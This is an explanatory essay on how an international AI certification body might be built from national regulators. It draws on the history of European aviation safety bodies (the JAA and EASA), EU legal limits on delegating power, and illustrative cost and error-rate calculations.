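# How an international AI certification body could be built from national regulators

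## What is certification, and what changes when it moves above the state?

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product, an organisation or a person meets stated requirements. Aviation regulators certify aircraft designs and pilots, government security agencies certify the chips in bank cards, and private auditors certify companies' management procedures. Certificates for AI are newer, and no body above the state issues them. National regulators hold the legal power to demand them, and national institutes hold much of the public expertise. Anyone proposing an international AI certifier therefore has to explain how the new body would get that power and expertise. European governments have moved certification above the state in aviation and, more recently, in cybersecurity.

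### Who does what

Somebody first has to write the requirements. A parliament can put them in a law, a standards organisation in a technical standard, or an industry in rules for its own members. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the three companies want industry rules, set by a body modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

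Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection and document review behind a certificate. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, counts the certificate itself as part of the process. It sorts assessors by their stake in the result. A developer that tests its own model is a "first party", a customer who tests the model before buying it is a "second party", and a "third party" is independent of the developer and has no interest as a user. Only a third party's statement counts as certification, while the same statement from the developer is called a declaration. A consultant who works under the developer's control counts as the developer.

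Different bodies can share the testing work. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and split each into the steps of developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For civil aircraft, public bodies are heavily involved in every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

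The issuing body then reviews the evidence, decides, and issues a statement in its own name. ISO/IEC caution that such a statement gives no legal guarantee by itself. Its force comes from whoever requires it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the main EU law on aviation safety, an aircraft design must have a type certificate, which approves the design rather than any individual aircraft. A voluntary certificate has only the weight that customers and insurers choose to give it.

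Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a testing or certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent. ERA's *Notification*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, defines notification as the step in which a member state informs the Commission and the other member states that it has designated a tester under product law (a "notified body"). According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)679* (2022), the state is then responsible to the others for that tester's competence, and accreditation is the most common way of checking it. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) also bars the designating authority from competing commercially with the testers it designates.

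The body that issued a certificate can normally suspend or withdraw it. Under EU aviation law, the European Commission can also intervene. If it considers that a certificate holder no longer complies, it can require the responsible member state to act, and the certificate loses its validity across the EU until the Commission is satisfied. Withdrawal matters for AI because developers change their systems often. Without repeat checks, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, a certificate may describe a system that is no longer in use.

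### What an AI certificate could cover

A certifier could examine a model, a finished product or a developer's safety procedures, and these are very different jobs.

The model is the hardest of them to certify. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other firms build it into their own products, so the certifier has to assess what the model could do in the wrong hands and how well its safeguards hold, as well as whether it does its job. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to run the safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. By their rough estimate, a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US could need hundreds of staff for this.

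The question is narrower for a finished product because it has a stated purpose. For example, the question might be whether a system screens job applicants within the rules. The EU's AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems, with either an internal check by the provider or an outside assessment by a notified body (*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, 2026).

Certification is already in use for procedures. ISO 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation develops, deploys and oversees AI. In July 2026 Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) described a typical case: the British Assessment Bureau audited Dynascale, a small technology group, found no breaches of the standard and awarded the certificate. The certificate does not amount to approval of Dynascale's products. *Self-Certification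 of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that ISO 42001 is a standard for managing an organisation, and that holding the certificate does not amount to compliance with the AI Act. A developer can follow its procedures faithfully and still release a dangerous model if the procedures are weak. But a certificate for procedures remains valid after the next model update, while a certificate for a model may not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding version for the leading AI companies, with outside auditors continuously assessing their safety and security practices at graded levels of assurance.

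Certification depends on requirements precise enough for a system to fail them. In 2023 the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation interviewed experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reported that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, because principles, standards and assessment techniques have to develop first. The report still advised starting the discussion early, and suggested that the people and firms who assess AI could themselves become certified.

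### Four arrangements between countries

A developer that sells in many countries needs to know whose certificates each country accepts. Countries can settle this in four ways, ranging from no central authority to a strong one.

Under **separate national approval**, each country runs its own investigation and issues its own certificate. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes fragmented AI rules under which firms do not know which standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance.

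**Mutual recognition** is an arrangement in which authorities accept each other's certificates or test results instead of repeating the work. Accreditation bodies have been building a worldwide network of such agreements since 1996, so that one test can be accepted in many markets. Each participant relies on the others' competence, and no central body directs them.

In a **shared investigation with national certificates**, specialists from several authorities form one team and examine the product once. Each country then uses the team's findings to decide whether to issue its own certificate, as European aviation authorities did before the EU created its own agency.

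**One certificate valid everywhere** removes the need for each state to give its own approval. In EU aviation, a certificate holds in every member state "without further requirements or evaluation". This differs from mutual recognition in the source of the duty: states must accept the certificate because a law above them requires it, whatever they think of the issuer. Such a system usually involves a supranational body, meaning one above the state whose decisions bind member states and firms directly, without a further national decision.

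The more countries rely on a common investigation or certificate, the more they need harmonisation, which means making both the requirements and the way authorities apply them the same across countries. Agreeing on the text of the requirements is usually easier than getting authorities to apply them in the same way.

To illustrate the money at stake, suppose 27 countries require a certificate for the same AI system, an investigation costs €1 million, and issuing a certificate costs €50,000.

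| Arrangement | Investigations | Certificates | Total cost (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national approval | 27 | 27 | €28.35 million |
| Mutual recognition, with full trust | 1 | 1 | €1.05 million |
| Shared investigation, national certificates | 1 | 27 | €2.35 million |
| One certificate valid everywhere | 1 | 1 | €1.05 million |

Nearly all the saving comes from ending duplicate investigations. Going from 27 investigations to one saves €26 million, and going from 27 certificates to one saves another €1.3 million. A government that cares only about cost therefore has little reason to give up issuing its own certificates. In theory, mutual recognition is as cheap as a single certificate and needs no central body.

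The figure for mutual recognition assumes full trust. If each of the other 26 authorities repeats a tenth of the investigation before accepting the result, the cost rises by €2.6 million, to €3.65 million. The table also leaves out the cost of negotiating common requirements and running a central body, much of which governments would have to pay before the first certificate was issued.

National signatures can also delay a product. Suppose that after a shared investigation each authority has a 2% chance (again an invented number) of withholding its certificate, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 27 withholds its certificate is 1 − 0.98²⁷, or about 42%. The developer therefore has a good chance of finding part of the market closed, even though each authority is acting reasonably.

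### Four powers that can move separately

The term "central authority" is too broad to describe what states give up, because writing the rules, issuing certificates, inspecting national authorities and punishing non-compliance are separate powers. A state can hand over one and keep the rest. EU aviation law divides these powers among several bodies.

- **Writing rules.** The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts technical rules and the Commission adopts them. The Commission may not change their technical content without first coordinating with the agency. EASA also issues detailed specifications and guidance on its own authority.
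- **Issuing certificates.** EASA issues the type certificates for aircraft designs. National authorities issue many of the other certificates in the system.
- **Inspecting national authorities.** EASA checks how member states apply the common rules. Its inspectors can demand documents, question officials and enter premises, subject to national law, and they report to the Commission.
- **Punishing non-compliance.** The Commission can impose fines of up to 4% of annual income or turnover, but only when EASA asks for them, and only on those who hold an EASA certificate or have made a declaration to the agency.

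Each power is worth less without the others. A body that only writes rules gets 27 interpretations of them. One that only issues certificates depends on requirements that someone else can change. Inspection on its own may be the easiest power for states to grant, since the experts stay where they are, but an inspector who finds a failing authority and cannot sanction it can do little beyond publishing the finding. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of countries, scores such capacities separately. One item is whether a country's accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement, and others are whether its authorities have joined cross-border investigations or ruled on foreign AI providers. A country can easily join the arrangement without having the enforcement capacity.

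### The weakest authority

Relying on one investigation costs less than repeating it in each country, but it may be less safe, because a certificate that every country accepts is only as reliable as the authority that issued it.

In another invented case, 26 authorities each wrongly pass 1% of the unsafe products that come before them, and one lax authority wrongly passes 10%. Under separate national approval, the lax authority endangers only its own public, but under mutual recognition, the products it certifies can be sold in all 27 markets.

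The damage depends on where developers apply. If a share *s* of unsafe products goes to the lax authority, the proportion of unsafe products that reaches the common market is 1% + 9% × *s*. When applications are spread evenly, *s* is 1/27 and the result is about 1.3%, hardly worse than before. When applicants may choose and most of them learn which authority is easiest, *s* approaches 1 and the proportion approaches 10% throughout the common market. People would then be almost no safer even if the other 26 authorities cut their own errors to zero.

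Even honest developers may do this, because a lax authority is often also quick and cheap. Faveri and colleagues call the practice venue shopping, and they count avoiding it among the purposes of regulatory interoperability, their term for deliberate overlap and consistency between countries' rules. Consistent rules are not enough, though, because all 27 authorities in the example could be working from the same text and differ only in how carefully they apply it.

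The risk grows if a developer can try again elsewhere after a refusal. If the authorities' mistakes were independent, an unsafe product submitted to all 27 would have a 1 − (0.99²⁶ × 0.90), or about 31%, chance of being approved at least once. Real mistakes tend to coincide, since a flaw hard to find in one laboratory is hard to find in the next, so the true figure would probably lie between 10% and 31%. A shared register of refusals would help and would be cheap.

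The other remedies require states to give something up. They could assign each applicant to the authority of its home country instead of letting developers choose, but the leading AI developers are concentrated in a few countries, so one or two authorities would decide for everyone. They could let an outside body inspect a lax authority and suspend recognition of its certificates. Or they could have a single central body issue all certificates, which would stop developers from shopping between authorities.

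In that last case, the central body's error rate applies in every market. If it is 1%, the public is as safe as it was under the careful national authorities, but if it is 10%, no other authority is there to catch the additional mistakes. Under separate approval, an unsafe product had to get past 27 authorities to reach all 27 markets, and the €26 million of duplicated investigation paid for that protection.

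## Why did voluntary cooperation between aviation authorities fall short?

Until 1970, each European country investigated new aircraft designs separately. A manufacturer could end up building a different version of the same aircraft for every country it sold to, as Learmount recalled in *Flight International* in 1999. Boeing faced the same repeated tests when it sold into Europe, as did the British and French firms building Concorde.

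In 1970 national aviation authorities formed the Joint Airworthiness Authorities, which later became the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA). They wanted common design codes for large aeroplanes and engines so that multinational projects such as Airbus could follow the same rules. The JAA was a network of regulators with no regulatory power of its own. It lasted 39 years, long enough to see what authorities could and could not achieve by agreement alone.

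### From aircraft designs to pilots

The JAA published its codes as Joint Aviation Requirements (JARs). From 1987 its members extended them beyond aircraft design to maintenance and flight operations, and then to licensing pilots and other crew. Schout (2011), in *Framework for assessing the added value of an EU agency*, compared the JAA with its successor, partly through interviews with officials and industry staff, nearly all of whom had dealt with both. The requirements for hardware advanced much faster than those for operations. Limits on flying hours, for example, affect crews' working conditions and airlines' costs, so safety engineers could not settle them among themselves.

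According to EASA's *Protocol to the Cyprus Arrangements*, the authorities signed the Cyprus Arrangements on 11 September 1990, agreeing to respect the JARs and work towards a high and consistent level of safety. The signatories were aviation authorities rather than governments, and the document was not a treaty. Ratajczyk (2014), in *Regional aviation safety organisations*, calls this a pragmatic choice because the JAA could start and grow without changing any state's rights or obligations under international law. But the authorities also kept the right to adopt national variants of the common requirements.

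The informality also caused practical problems. The JAA had no legal personality, so it could not hire staff or rent offices in its own name, and its members set up a foundation under Dutch law to do this for them. Even so, by 1999 the JAA had 19 full members, some of them outside the EU, and another 10 states were waiting to join.

### How a design won approval

Around 20 senior experts from the national authorities ran the JAA's rule-writing, each covering a field such as structural design. For each new requirement, they picked two experts in the same field from different countries to lead a small team. The team consulted manufacturers and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published a draft, and usually gave industry and the national authorities three months to comment.

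Once the requirements existed, the approval of an aircraft design went through three stages.

1. Specialists from several national authorities formed a joint team and investigated the design against the JARs. The manufacturer could seek FAA approval at the same time.
2. The team produced one set of technical findings for all the participating authorities. The JAA could recommend that its members accept the result, but it could not issue a certificate.
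3. Each state's authority issued its own type certificate under its own law. It could also add a national variant, meaning an extra or different condition that applied only in that country.

Ratajczyk judges this part of the JAA quite successful. It probably succeeded because the joint team removed the most expensive duplication, as in the invented example of the 27 countries.

Schout's interviewees disagreed about how much the remaining national step cost. Some pointed to the expense of taking the Airbus A380's parts through 27 different procedures. Others answered that the JAA had already handled the A320, A330 and A340, and that states routinely accepted the teams' findings. Schout found little analysis to show that the JAA was underperforming. But when a state did insist on a national variant, the manufacturer had to alter the aircraft for that market alone, which could be expensive.

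### A common text without legal force

A JAR had legal force in a country only after that country wrote it into its own law. Until then, an authority could follow the requirement in its daily work but could not enforce it against an airline or workshop that refused to comply. SKYbrary's *European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)*, an article in an online aviation safety reference, treats this need for national adoption as the main difference between the JAA and EASA.

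Many states never finished implementing the JAA's requirements. In 2003, thirteen years after the Cyprus Arrangements, the JAA published a list of its members' progress on the seven main groups of requirements, in what Learmount called a "name-and-shame exercise".

| State | Groups of JARs in national law, out of seven (2003) |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 7 |
| France, Germany | 6 |
| Italy | 5 |
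| Spain | 4 |
| Greece, Portugal, Turkey | part of one |

Klaus Koplin, the JAA's secretary general, said at the time that "99% are using JARs even if they cannot be enforced". This was his own estimate, and he mentioned no survey to support it. But it is plausible that an authority would use a code its own experts had helped to write, whether or not its parliament had made it law. Koplin still thought the lack of enforcement was bad for standardisation and safety.

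Reluctance was only part of the reason for the delay. Koplin said in 1999 that many states were struggling to put the rules into their own language and legal system without changing the meaning the JAA intended.

Even two states that had adopted the same text could apply it differently. A design code may require that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", and engineers at two authorities can agree on those words but disagree about whether a manufacturer's analysis meets them. EASA gives this as a reason for its own existence, arguing that common rules do not guarantee uniform results where the certifier has to use technical discretion. It also says that differing interpretations under the JAA raised firms' compliance costs. EASA replaced the JAA, so it has an interest in this account, and it gives no figures. The point about discretion is still convincing, and it applies more strongly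 to AI, where "adequate safeguards" is a much vaguer test than "extremely improbable".

The EU tried to supply the missing legal force. In 1991 the Council of the European Communities adopted a regulation to harmonise technical requirements in aviation, reasoning that restrictions on moving aircraft between member states would distort the common market. The regulation drew on the JAA's codes and made them binding within the EU. But each time the JAA revised a code, the EU had to go through its own procedure to adopt the change. Schout's interviewees described the JAA working on version 12 of a requirement while the EU was still on version 3. The Commission was unlikely to take a state to court for breaking a rule that the experts had long since replaced.

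The delay arose largely because technicians from the national authorities wrote the JARs, while ministry officials, who were warier of binding their countries, negotiated the EU version. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)595* (2000), in which the Commission argued for a new agency, adds that some interested parties used the EU negotiations to reopen disputes they had lost when the JARs were written. It also says that the JAA's proposals, though "certainly satisfactory in terms of safety", often conflicted with other EU obligations, so lawyers had to rephrase them without changing their technical meaning.

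Tests for AI models change faster than aviation codes. If a voluntary body wrote AI requirements and a legislature copied them into law, the requirements could be out of date before the law took effect.

### Checks that an authority had to ask for

Joint teams assessed aircraft designs. For people and firms involved with aircraft, such as pilots, factories and repair workshops, the JAA relied on mutual recognition, which worked only if each authority did its checks properly. To test this, the JAA sent staff from other national authorities on standardisation visits to examine how an authority applied the common requirements.

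EASA's *Working Arrangement on Transfer of Certain Standardisation Co-ordination Activities*, signed in November 2004, sets out the procedure for mutual recognition. After an authority applied, a team visited it, wrote reports and made a final recommendation. If the JAA accepted the recommendation, it issued a statement of mutual recognition for that authority, covering an area such as maintenance or production. If the team found serious deficiencies, further visits followed, and Schout reports that an authority could lose its recognition after repeated failures.

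That was a real sanction, because a repair workshop loses foreign customers when other countries stop accepting its approval. But it worked only on authorities that wanted recognition. The Cyprus Arrangements were not binding and left all enforcement powers with the states, so a visit, unlike EASA's later inspections, required the authority's consent. An authority could refuse a visit or never apply, and go without the JAA's endorsement. One with few firms selling abroad had little to lose by doing so, however badly it did its work.

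Recognition, too, remained a national decision. The JAA could only recommend that its members accept one another's certificates, and Ratajczyk found that members did not follow these recommendations uniformly. The recommendations also referred to different amendments of the JARs. As a result, some countries accepted a certificate while others did not, most visibly with pilots' licences.

Voluntary cooperation fell short partly because it required so many separate decisions. Each of the 19 full members had to decide whether to recognise licences from the 18 others, which made 342 decisions for a single type of licence. Each decision could go out of date when the JAA amended the requirement or one of the two states changed its law. For aircraft maintenance licences, the JAA put each state through a review board and then sent out letters recommending recognition. EASA's *Mutual recognition of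 certificates* still warns that an unrecognised certificate may look just like a recognised one.

### The call for a single organisation

Industry soon lost patience with the JAA. In December 1992, little more than two years after the signing in Cyprus, the JAA's board met the European aviation associations to discuss a single European airworthiness organisation. Ratajczyk reports from the archives that the industry regarded such an organisation as urgently needed. By 1998 Neil Kinnock, the European transport commissioner, was saying that the JAA "has not produced the single system sought by the industry".

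The Commission had its own objections to the JAA, which regulated matters that affected the single market and social policy, such as crews' working hours, outside the EU's institutions. The Commission wanted a body comparable to the FAA that could gradually integrate the national systems.

National ministries also wanted change. Schout found that they resented the experts for making European agreements without them and for ignoring the social and environmental side of aviation. The experts described the ministry officials as "third rate". The industry thought the JAA had too little power over national authorities, while the ministries thought its experts had too much freedom, so their complaints supported different kinds of new organisation.

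Agreement on the goal of a single agency did not bring quick results. In 2000 FlightGlobal reported that no JAA state had ever opposed the ideal, but that politicians and civil servants recoiled once they saw in detail which powers they would have to give up. An attempt to create the agency by treaty failed before the EU founded EASA in 2002.

### Was the JAA a failure?

Peters and Pierre (2009) studied the transfer of authority from the JAA to EASA and called the JAA an "amazingly loose" club. Schout quotes this phrase and disagrees with it, concluding that the criticism of the JAA was largely unjustified. Schout attributes some of the criticism to groupthink among officials and to a mistaken hope in industry of getting governments out of the process.

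Schout bases his case mainly on the quality of the JAA's rule-writing. The JAA produced thousands of standards and procedures, and revised them much faster than the EU could. A new measure typically drew only 10 to 20 complaints, which he takes as a sign that the consultation had worked. Firms had no formal right of appeal, but they were closely involved in drafting the rules. Schout also notes that nobody in industry had used EASA's appeal board by early 2010.

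This is good evidence that the JAA wrote good rules, but weaker evidence that the system as a whole worked, because Schout set out to compare how the two bodies made rules, not how national authorities applied them. The low number of complaints about a rule doesn't show whether Greece and Germany enforced it in the same way. Many of the people who praised the JAA's expertise were its own experts. Schout also accepts that political problems blocked progress in sensitive areas.

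Koplin's assessment in 1999 was more modest and seems about right. The JAA had just adopted the last of its planned requirements. He was pleased that such an informal group had managed it, and said, "This is the maximum that a system like this can achieve."

The complaints from industry and the Commission were about cost, delay and unequal treatment, not about the JAA letting unsafe aircraft fly. With AI too, governments may have to decide whether to replace a voluntary arrangement before it has visibly failed on safety.

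### What the successor inherited

EASA adopted the JARs almost word for word. It also kept much of the JAA's way of working, since it could not have built a new regulatory system right away. In November 2003, two months after it started work, it joined the JAA as a member authority and could vote for the EU's national authorities in matters where the EU had exclusive power. A year later it took over coordinating the JAA's standardisation visits, because the JAA's coordinators were leaving and the JAA did not plan to replace them. EASA kept the JAA's procedures for the time being and used the same national experts on the teams.

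Those experts had spent years on joint teams with colleagues from other countries, and they brought those working relationships with them. An EU agency set up in 1970 would have had to write the codes while also finding people who trusted one another's findings.

The JAA operated alongside its successor, EASA, for several years because EASA at first handled only design approval and continued airworthiness. Flight operations and pilots' licences stayed under the JARs, which were still unenforceable in states that had not adopted them. Once the EU extended EASA's powers to these fields, the JAA had little left to do. According to an agreement between EASA and Georgia's aviation agency, the heads of Europe's aviation authorities decided in March 2008 to dissolve it, and the Cyprus Arrangements ended on 30 June 2009. The JAA's training organisation survived as a body associated with the European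 Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC).

Some countries outside the EU lost influence when EASA replaced the JAA. They had helped write the JAA's requirements as full members, but afterwards some took part in EASA without a vote, and others had no part in its decisions. Claude Probst, the Commission's head of air safety, had said of the plan for an EU agency that such countries "can take it or leave it". FlightGlobal expected them to take it, since they were already following the JAA's rules.

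## How did the EU aviation agency get binding powers, and which powers did states keep?

The JAA's non-EU members lost their votes because of the legal form that the EU chose for the new agency. In December 1996 the European Commission had first proposed creating a European aviation safety authority by treaty, which countries outside the EU could also have signed and joined as equals. Governments worked on that plan for more than three years before abandoning it, largely because the authority's rules would have had direct legal force in countries whose constitutions did not provide for this. EASA, the agency that the EU founded instead, has weaker formal powers than the treaty body would have had, but they are backed by EU law, which every member state had already accepted as binding.

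### A treaty that needed new constitutions

Some large states were wary from early on, and O'Toole reported in the aviation press that France and the UK were among those reluctant to cede sovereignty over their airspace. By late 1997, according to George, national officials broadly agreed that the new body should issue type certificates, but they disagreed about how independently its executive should act. George also reported a suspicion that the talk of sovereignty hid senior national safety officials' worry about losing their jobs. Both motives may have played a part, but the constitutional difficulty turned out to be real.

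On 18 June 1998 the transport ministers of the 15 EU states agreed to go ahead with a treaty to create the authority. Flight International wrote that it could exist within 18 months. The ministers had not settled how to divide votes among the states. FlightGlobal reported that smaller countries wanted one vote each, while the UK, France and Germany wanted votes weighted by the size of each country's aviation industry.

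The European Commission's *Arbejdsdokument fra Kommissionen* (2000), the Danish text of a working document for ministers, describes a draft treaty under which the authority would have written the rules for designing, building, maintaining and operating aircraft. It would have issued type certificates itself and supervised national authorities as they issued everything else. Its rules would have been directly applicable, binding airlines and manufacturers without any national parliament passing them into law. The British minister Chris Mullin explained in a written answer in Hansard (2000) that the drafters saw this as the most effective way to get uniformly high standards.

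Direct application would have removed the need for national adoption that had held the JAA back. But a body that was neither a national parliament nor an EU institution would then have made law for Irish and Italian firms. Irish and Italian delegates raised this at the June 1998 meeting where ministers approved the plan. Ratajczyk reports from the Council's archives that they argued states would have to change their constitutions and perhaps hold referendums.

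The drafting continued anyway. Late in 1999, after national authorities had seen a full draft, Learmount and Moxon quoted a Commission source on the "enormous problems with the constitutional changes" that states would have to make. The Commission froze the project. George interviewed officials who said that Loyola de Palacio, the new transport commissioner, already thought a treaty organisation too cumbersome.

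The European Parliament was a further obstacle. Since the Amsterdam Treaty took effect in 1999, it had decided transport laws jointly with the Council of ministers. Under the aviation treaty, it would have handed that new power to an organisation in which it had no seat. The drafters had thought a council of the signatory governments would provide enough democratic control, since every state regarded the authority's tasks as administrative. The Commission now doubted this. It warned that ratification would be slow and might fail, and that the non-EU countries would probably find the loss of sovereignty just as hard to accept. Moxon reported that a dispute between the UK and Spain over Gibraltar's airport was also blocking the new authority.

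### What the EU itself could hand over

The EU also had to consider whether its treaties allowed it to give such powers away. The leading precedent concerned a planned fund that would pay owners of barges on the Rhine and Moselle to take surplus vessels out of service temporarily. The Commission asked the Court of Justice about the fund in 1976. The European Community, the part of today's EU that dealt with transport, would have set it up with Switzerland and six member states. The fund's general decisions would have applied directly in Switzerland and all nine countries then in the Community.

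In *Opinion 1/76* (1977), the European Court of Justice found the agreement incompatible with the Community's treaty, mainly because of who would have run the fund. National representatives would have taken the decisions in a field where member states had promised to act through common institutions. The Commission would have chaired the board without a vote, and an ordinary majority would have had to include at least three of five named states. The Court worried that repeated agreements of this kind would gradually and irreversibly undo the Community.

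The judges did not decide in general whether the Community could let an outside body make directly applicable rules, which was the question that mattered most for aviation. They said they did not need to, because the agreement defined the fund's powers so precisely that those powers were only executive. The fund could change the levy on barges, for example, but only within set limits or by a unanimous vote.

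An aviation authority that wrote all of Europe's safety rules would have had far more freedom. In February 1998, legal experts working for the Council questioned whether the EU could delegate so much. Ratajczyk concludes that the EU could probably have let a treaty body make individual decisions, such as granting a certificate, but not adopt general rules with direct force. That is a cautious reading, since the opinion left the point open. The Court's other objection may have been just as serious, because the aviation treaty also included a council where each signatory government would vote. The Commission accepted that it would have to consult the Court before the EU could join.

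If the drafters had cut the treaty down until it was safe, the authority could have issued certificates but only recommended rules, repeating the JAA's main weakness.

### The change of course

In March 1998, three months before ministers approved the treaty plan, Germany's delegation had argued that an EU-type body would solve the legal and political problems of an international organisation. The UK kept supporting the treaty because, according to Ratajczyk, it feared losing more power to Brussels. But the draft treaty would also have bound British firms directly, so the British objection seems to have been about who would control the agency. Governments would have run a treaty body themselves, while an EU agency would answer to the Commission, the European Parliament and the EU's court.

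Some in aviation shared the British unease. Koplin, the JAA's head, argued that politics should have no influence on safety decisions and disliked the idea of an authority inside the Commission. But in April 2000, the Commission's Claude Probst told a conference in Barcelona that the treaty model "has little chance of being implemented". Learmount reported that Probst's alternative was a "Community EASA", which the EU could set up with an ordinary regulation.

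In June 2000 the Council agreed that this was the most workable option, and the Commission published its proposal that September. According to the European Parliament's *Civil aviation* (2000), the Council broadly accepted the design in December but insisted that the agency should manage type certification fully. Parliament and the Council adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1592/2002* (2002) on 15 July 2002. It came into force that September, and EASA started work in September 2003. The EU route took 27 months from political agreement to a law in force, while the treaty route had taken longer without producing an agreed text.

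The same states could accept directly binding rules in 2002 because they had settled the constitutional question years before. An EU regulation applies in every member state without national legislation. In 1963 the Court described the Community as a legal order for which states "have limited their sovereign rights, albeit within limited fields". Ireland, for example, held its referendum on joining in 1972. EASA's founders relied on a transfer of sovereignty that voters and parliaments had already approved for much broader reasons, so no government had to ask them again in order to create the agency.

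The old problem remained for countries without such a transfer, such as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which take part in the EU's single market without being members. Their trade association, EFTA (2001), noted that if they joined the agency, the arrangements would have to fit their own constitutions.

### The Meroni doctrine

Moving the agency inside the EU removed the need for new constitutions but limited the powers it could be given. In 1958 the Court ruled on a complaint by Meroni, an Italian steel company. The High Authority, which ran Europe's common market in coal and steel, had let private-law bodies manage a levy on scrap metal. The Court held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court can check against objective criteria. It may not delegate more power than it has. It also may not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate's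 choices would then replace its own, and responsibility would pass to a body that the treaties did not create.

The principle has a democratic purpose. Lawmakers should decide how much risk the public must bear, and an agency should only determine whether a product stays within that limit. The Commission designed EASA around this distinction, arguing in its memorandum on EU Monitor that it could delegate power only under rules that limited the agency to "a technical judgment". It therefore divided the work into layers.

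1. Parliament and the Council put broad safety goals, the "essential requirements", into the law itself. For airworthiness they took these from an existing international standard.
2. The Commission adopts implementing rules, such as the procedure for obtaining a certificate, and a committee of national officials oversees this work.
3. EASA publishes detailed technical codes, which are not legally binding in themselves.
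4. EASA examines each design and decides whether it meets the requirements.

The last step involved some judgement about safety, although the Commission called it purely technical. A few months earlier, the Commission had conceded in a working document that nobody could write exhaustive rules for new aircraft when technology was changing so fast. The agency would need some freedom to decide which requirements a novel design had to meet, and an engineer who decides that is also helping to decide how much safety is enough. To limit this freedom, EASA must justify any departure from its published codes, and an applicant can take a decision to a board of appeal and then to the EU's court.

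A dispute over financial regulation tested how much freedom an EU agency can have. After the financial crisis, the EU gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) emergency power to restrict or ban short selling in any member state. Short sellers sell shares they do not own, hoping the price will fall. The UK asked the Court to annul the power, arguing that it gave ESMA very wide political discretion.

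The Court rejected every part of the British case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014) turned on the conditions in the law:

- ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that had cross-border implications, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little.
- It had to weigh listed factors, including whether a ban would do disproportionate harm to the markets.
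- It had to consult the EU's systemic risk board and notify the national authorities concerned.
- It had to review each measure at least every three months, so no measure could be permanent.

In the Court's view, these conditions defined the power precisely enough for judges to review its use, and so satisfied Meroni. The Court also confirmed that EU agencies may adopt measures that apply to everyone. It rejected the argument that the treaties let lawmakers delegate such powers only to the Commission, as the European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) explains. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013), the Court's legal adviser had recommended annulment four months earlier, on the separate ground that the power went beyond harmonising national laws.

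After this judgment, an EU agency can have strong powers if lawmakers specify when and how it may use them. Such rules would be hard to write for AI. A law requiring an agency to refuse certificates to "unsafe" models would leave the agency to decide how much risk is acceptable, and under Meroni that kind of choice belongs to the EU's institutions. Aviation lawmakers, by contrast, could copy their essential requirements from a standard that governments had agreed on long before.

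### What EASA can and cannot do

EASA's strongest power is over designs. The EU's *Regulation (EC) No 216/2008*, which replaced the 2002 law and governed the agency until 2018, gave EASA the power to issue, amend, suspend and revoke type certificates and to approve the companies that design aircraft. The executive director makes these decisions alone, without needing any member state's agreement, because national authorities and industry had both asked for safety decisions free of politics and national interests. Many of them blamed the JAA's committees for letting such interests in.

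EASA can also issue an airworthiness directive, an order to inspect, repair or stop flying every aircraft of a given type. In May 2011 it grounded all Dassault Falcon 7X business jets while investigators looked into an incident. Ratajczyk places these directives between an individual decision and a general rule, because each concerns one type of aircraft but binds everyone who operates it.

EASA can draft general rules, but only the EU institutions can adopt them. EASA also depends on the Commission to impose fines. It can help the Commission negotiate international agreements but cannot commit the EU to them.

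EASA's own technical codes are formally only guidance, but in practice they decide what a manufacturer has to build. When a manufacturer applies for a type certificate, EASA sends it a "certification basis", the list of requirements for that design. The list consists of the relevant code, any exceptions for which EASA has accepted an equivalent level of safety, and special conditions for features that the code does not cover. From then on the code binds that applicant. Ratajczyk argues that such codes have the value of law in practice, and points out that in the United States the equivalent requirements are part of federal regulations.

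This arrangement avoids the delay that had left EU law several versions behind the JAA. EASA can revise a code without waiting for the Commission or Parliament, and the new version takes effect through the next certification. The drawback is that a body with no power to legislate writes the requirements that matter most to manufacturers. Manufacturers can propose another way to reach the same level of safety, but they have to convince EASA that it works.

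In some fields the agency shares decisions with the states. One is flying hours, which had divided the JAA's members. Under the 2008 law, a member state may approve an airline's own flying-hours scheme even if it departs from EASA's specifications, but it must notify the agency first. EASA then has one month to assess the scheme on scientific and medical grounds. If the agency wants changes and the state refuses, the Commission decides.

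### Acting for the "State of Design"

Moving design approval to EASA created another legal problem, because the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind international civil aviation, gives its duties to states. The country responsible for an aircraft's design, the "State of Design", must for example tell other countries about safety problems that affect aircraft already in service. EASA is not a state, and the EU is not a party to the convention. Without a further change, France would still have owed these duties for Airbus aircraft that a French authority no longer certified.

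The EU solved this by having EASA act for its members. Under the 2008 law, EASA carries out the tasks of the state of design, manufacture or registry "on behalf of Member States", as far as they relate to design approval. In November 2003 the EU prepared a standard diplomatic note, and each member state informed the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that oversees the convention, that EASA was its authorised representative. This let ICAO audit EASA once for design approval, instead of auditing every member state, and add the result to each state's record.

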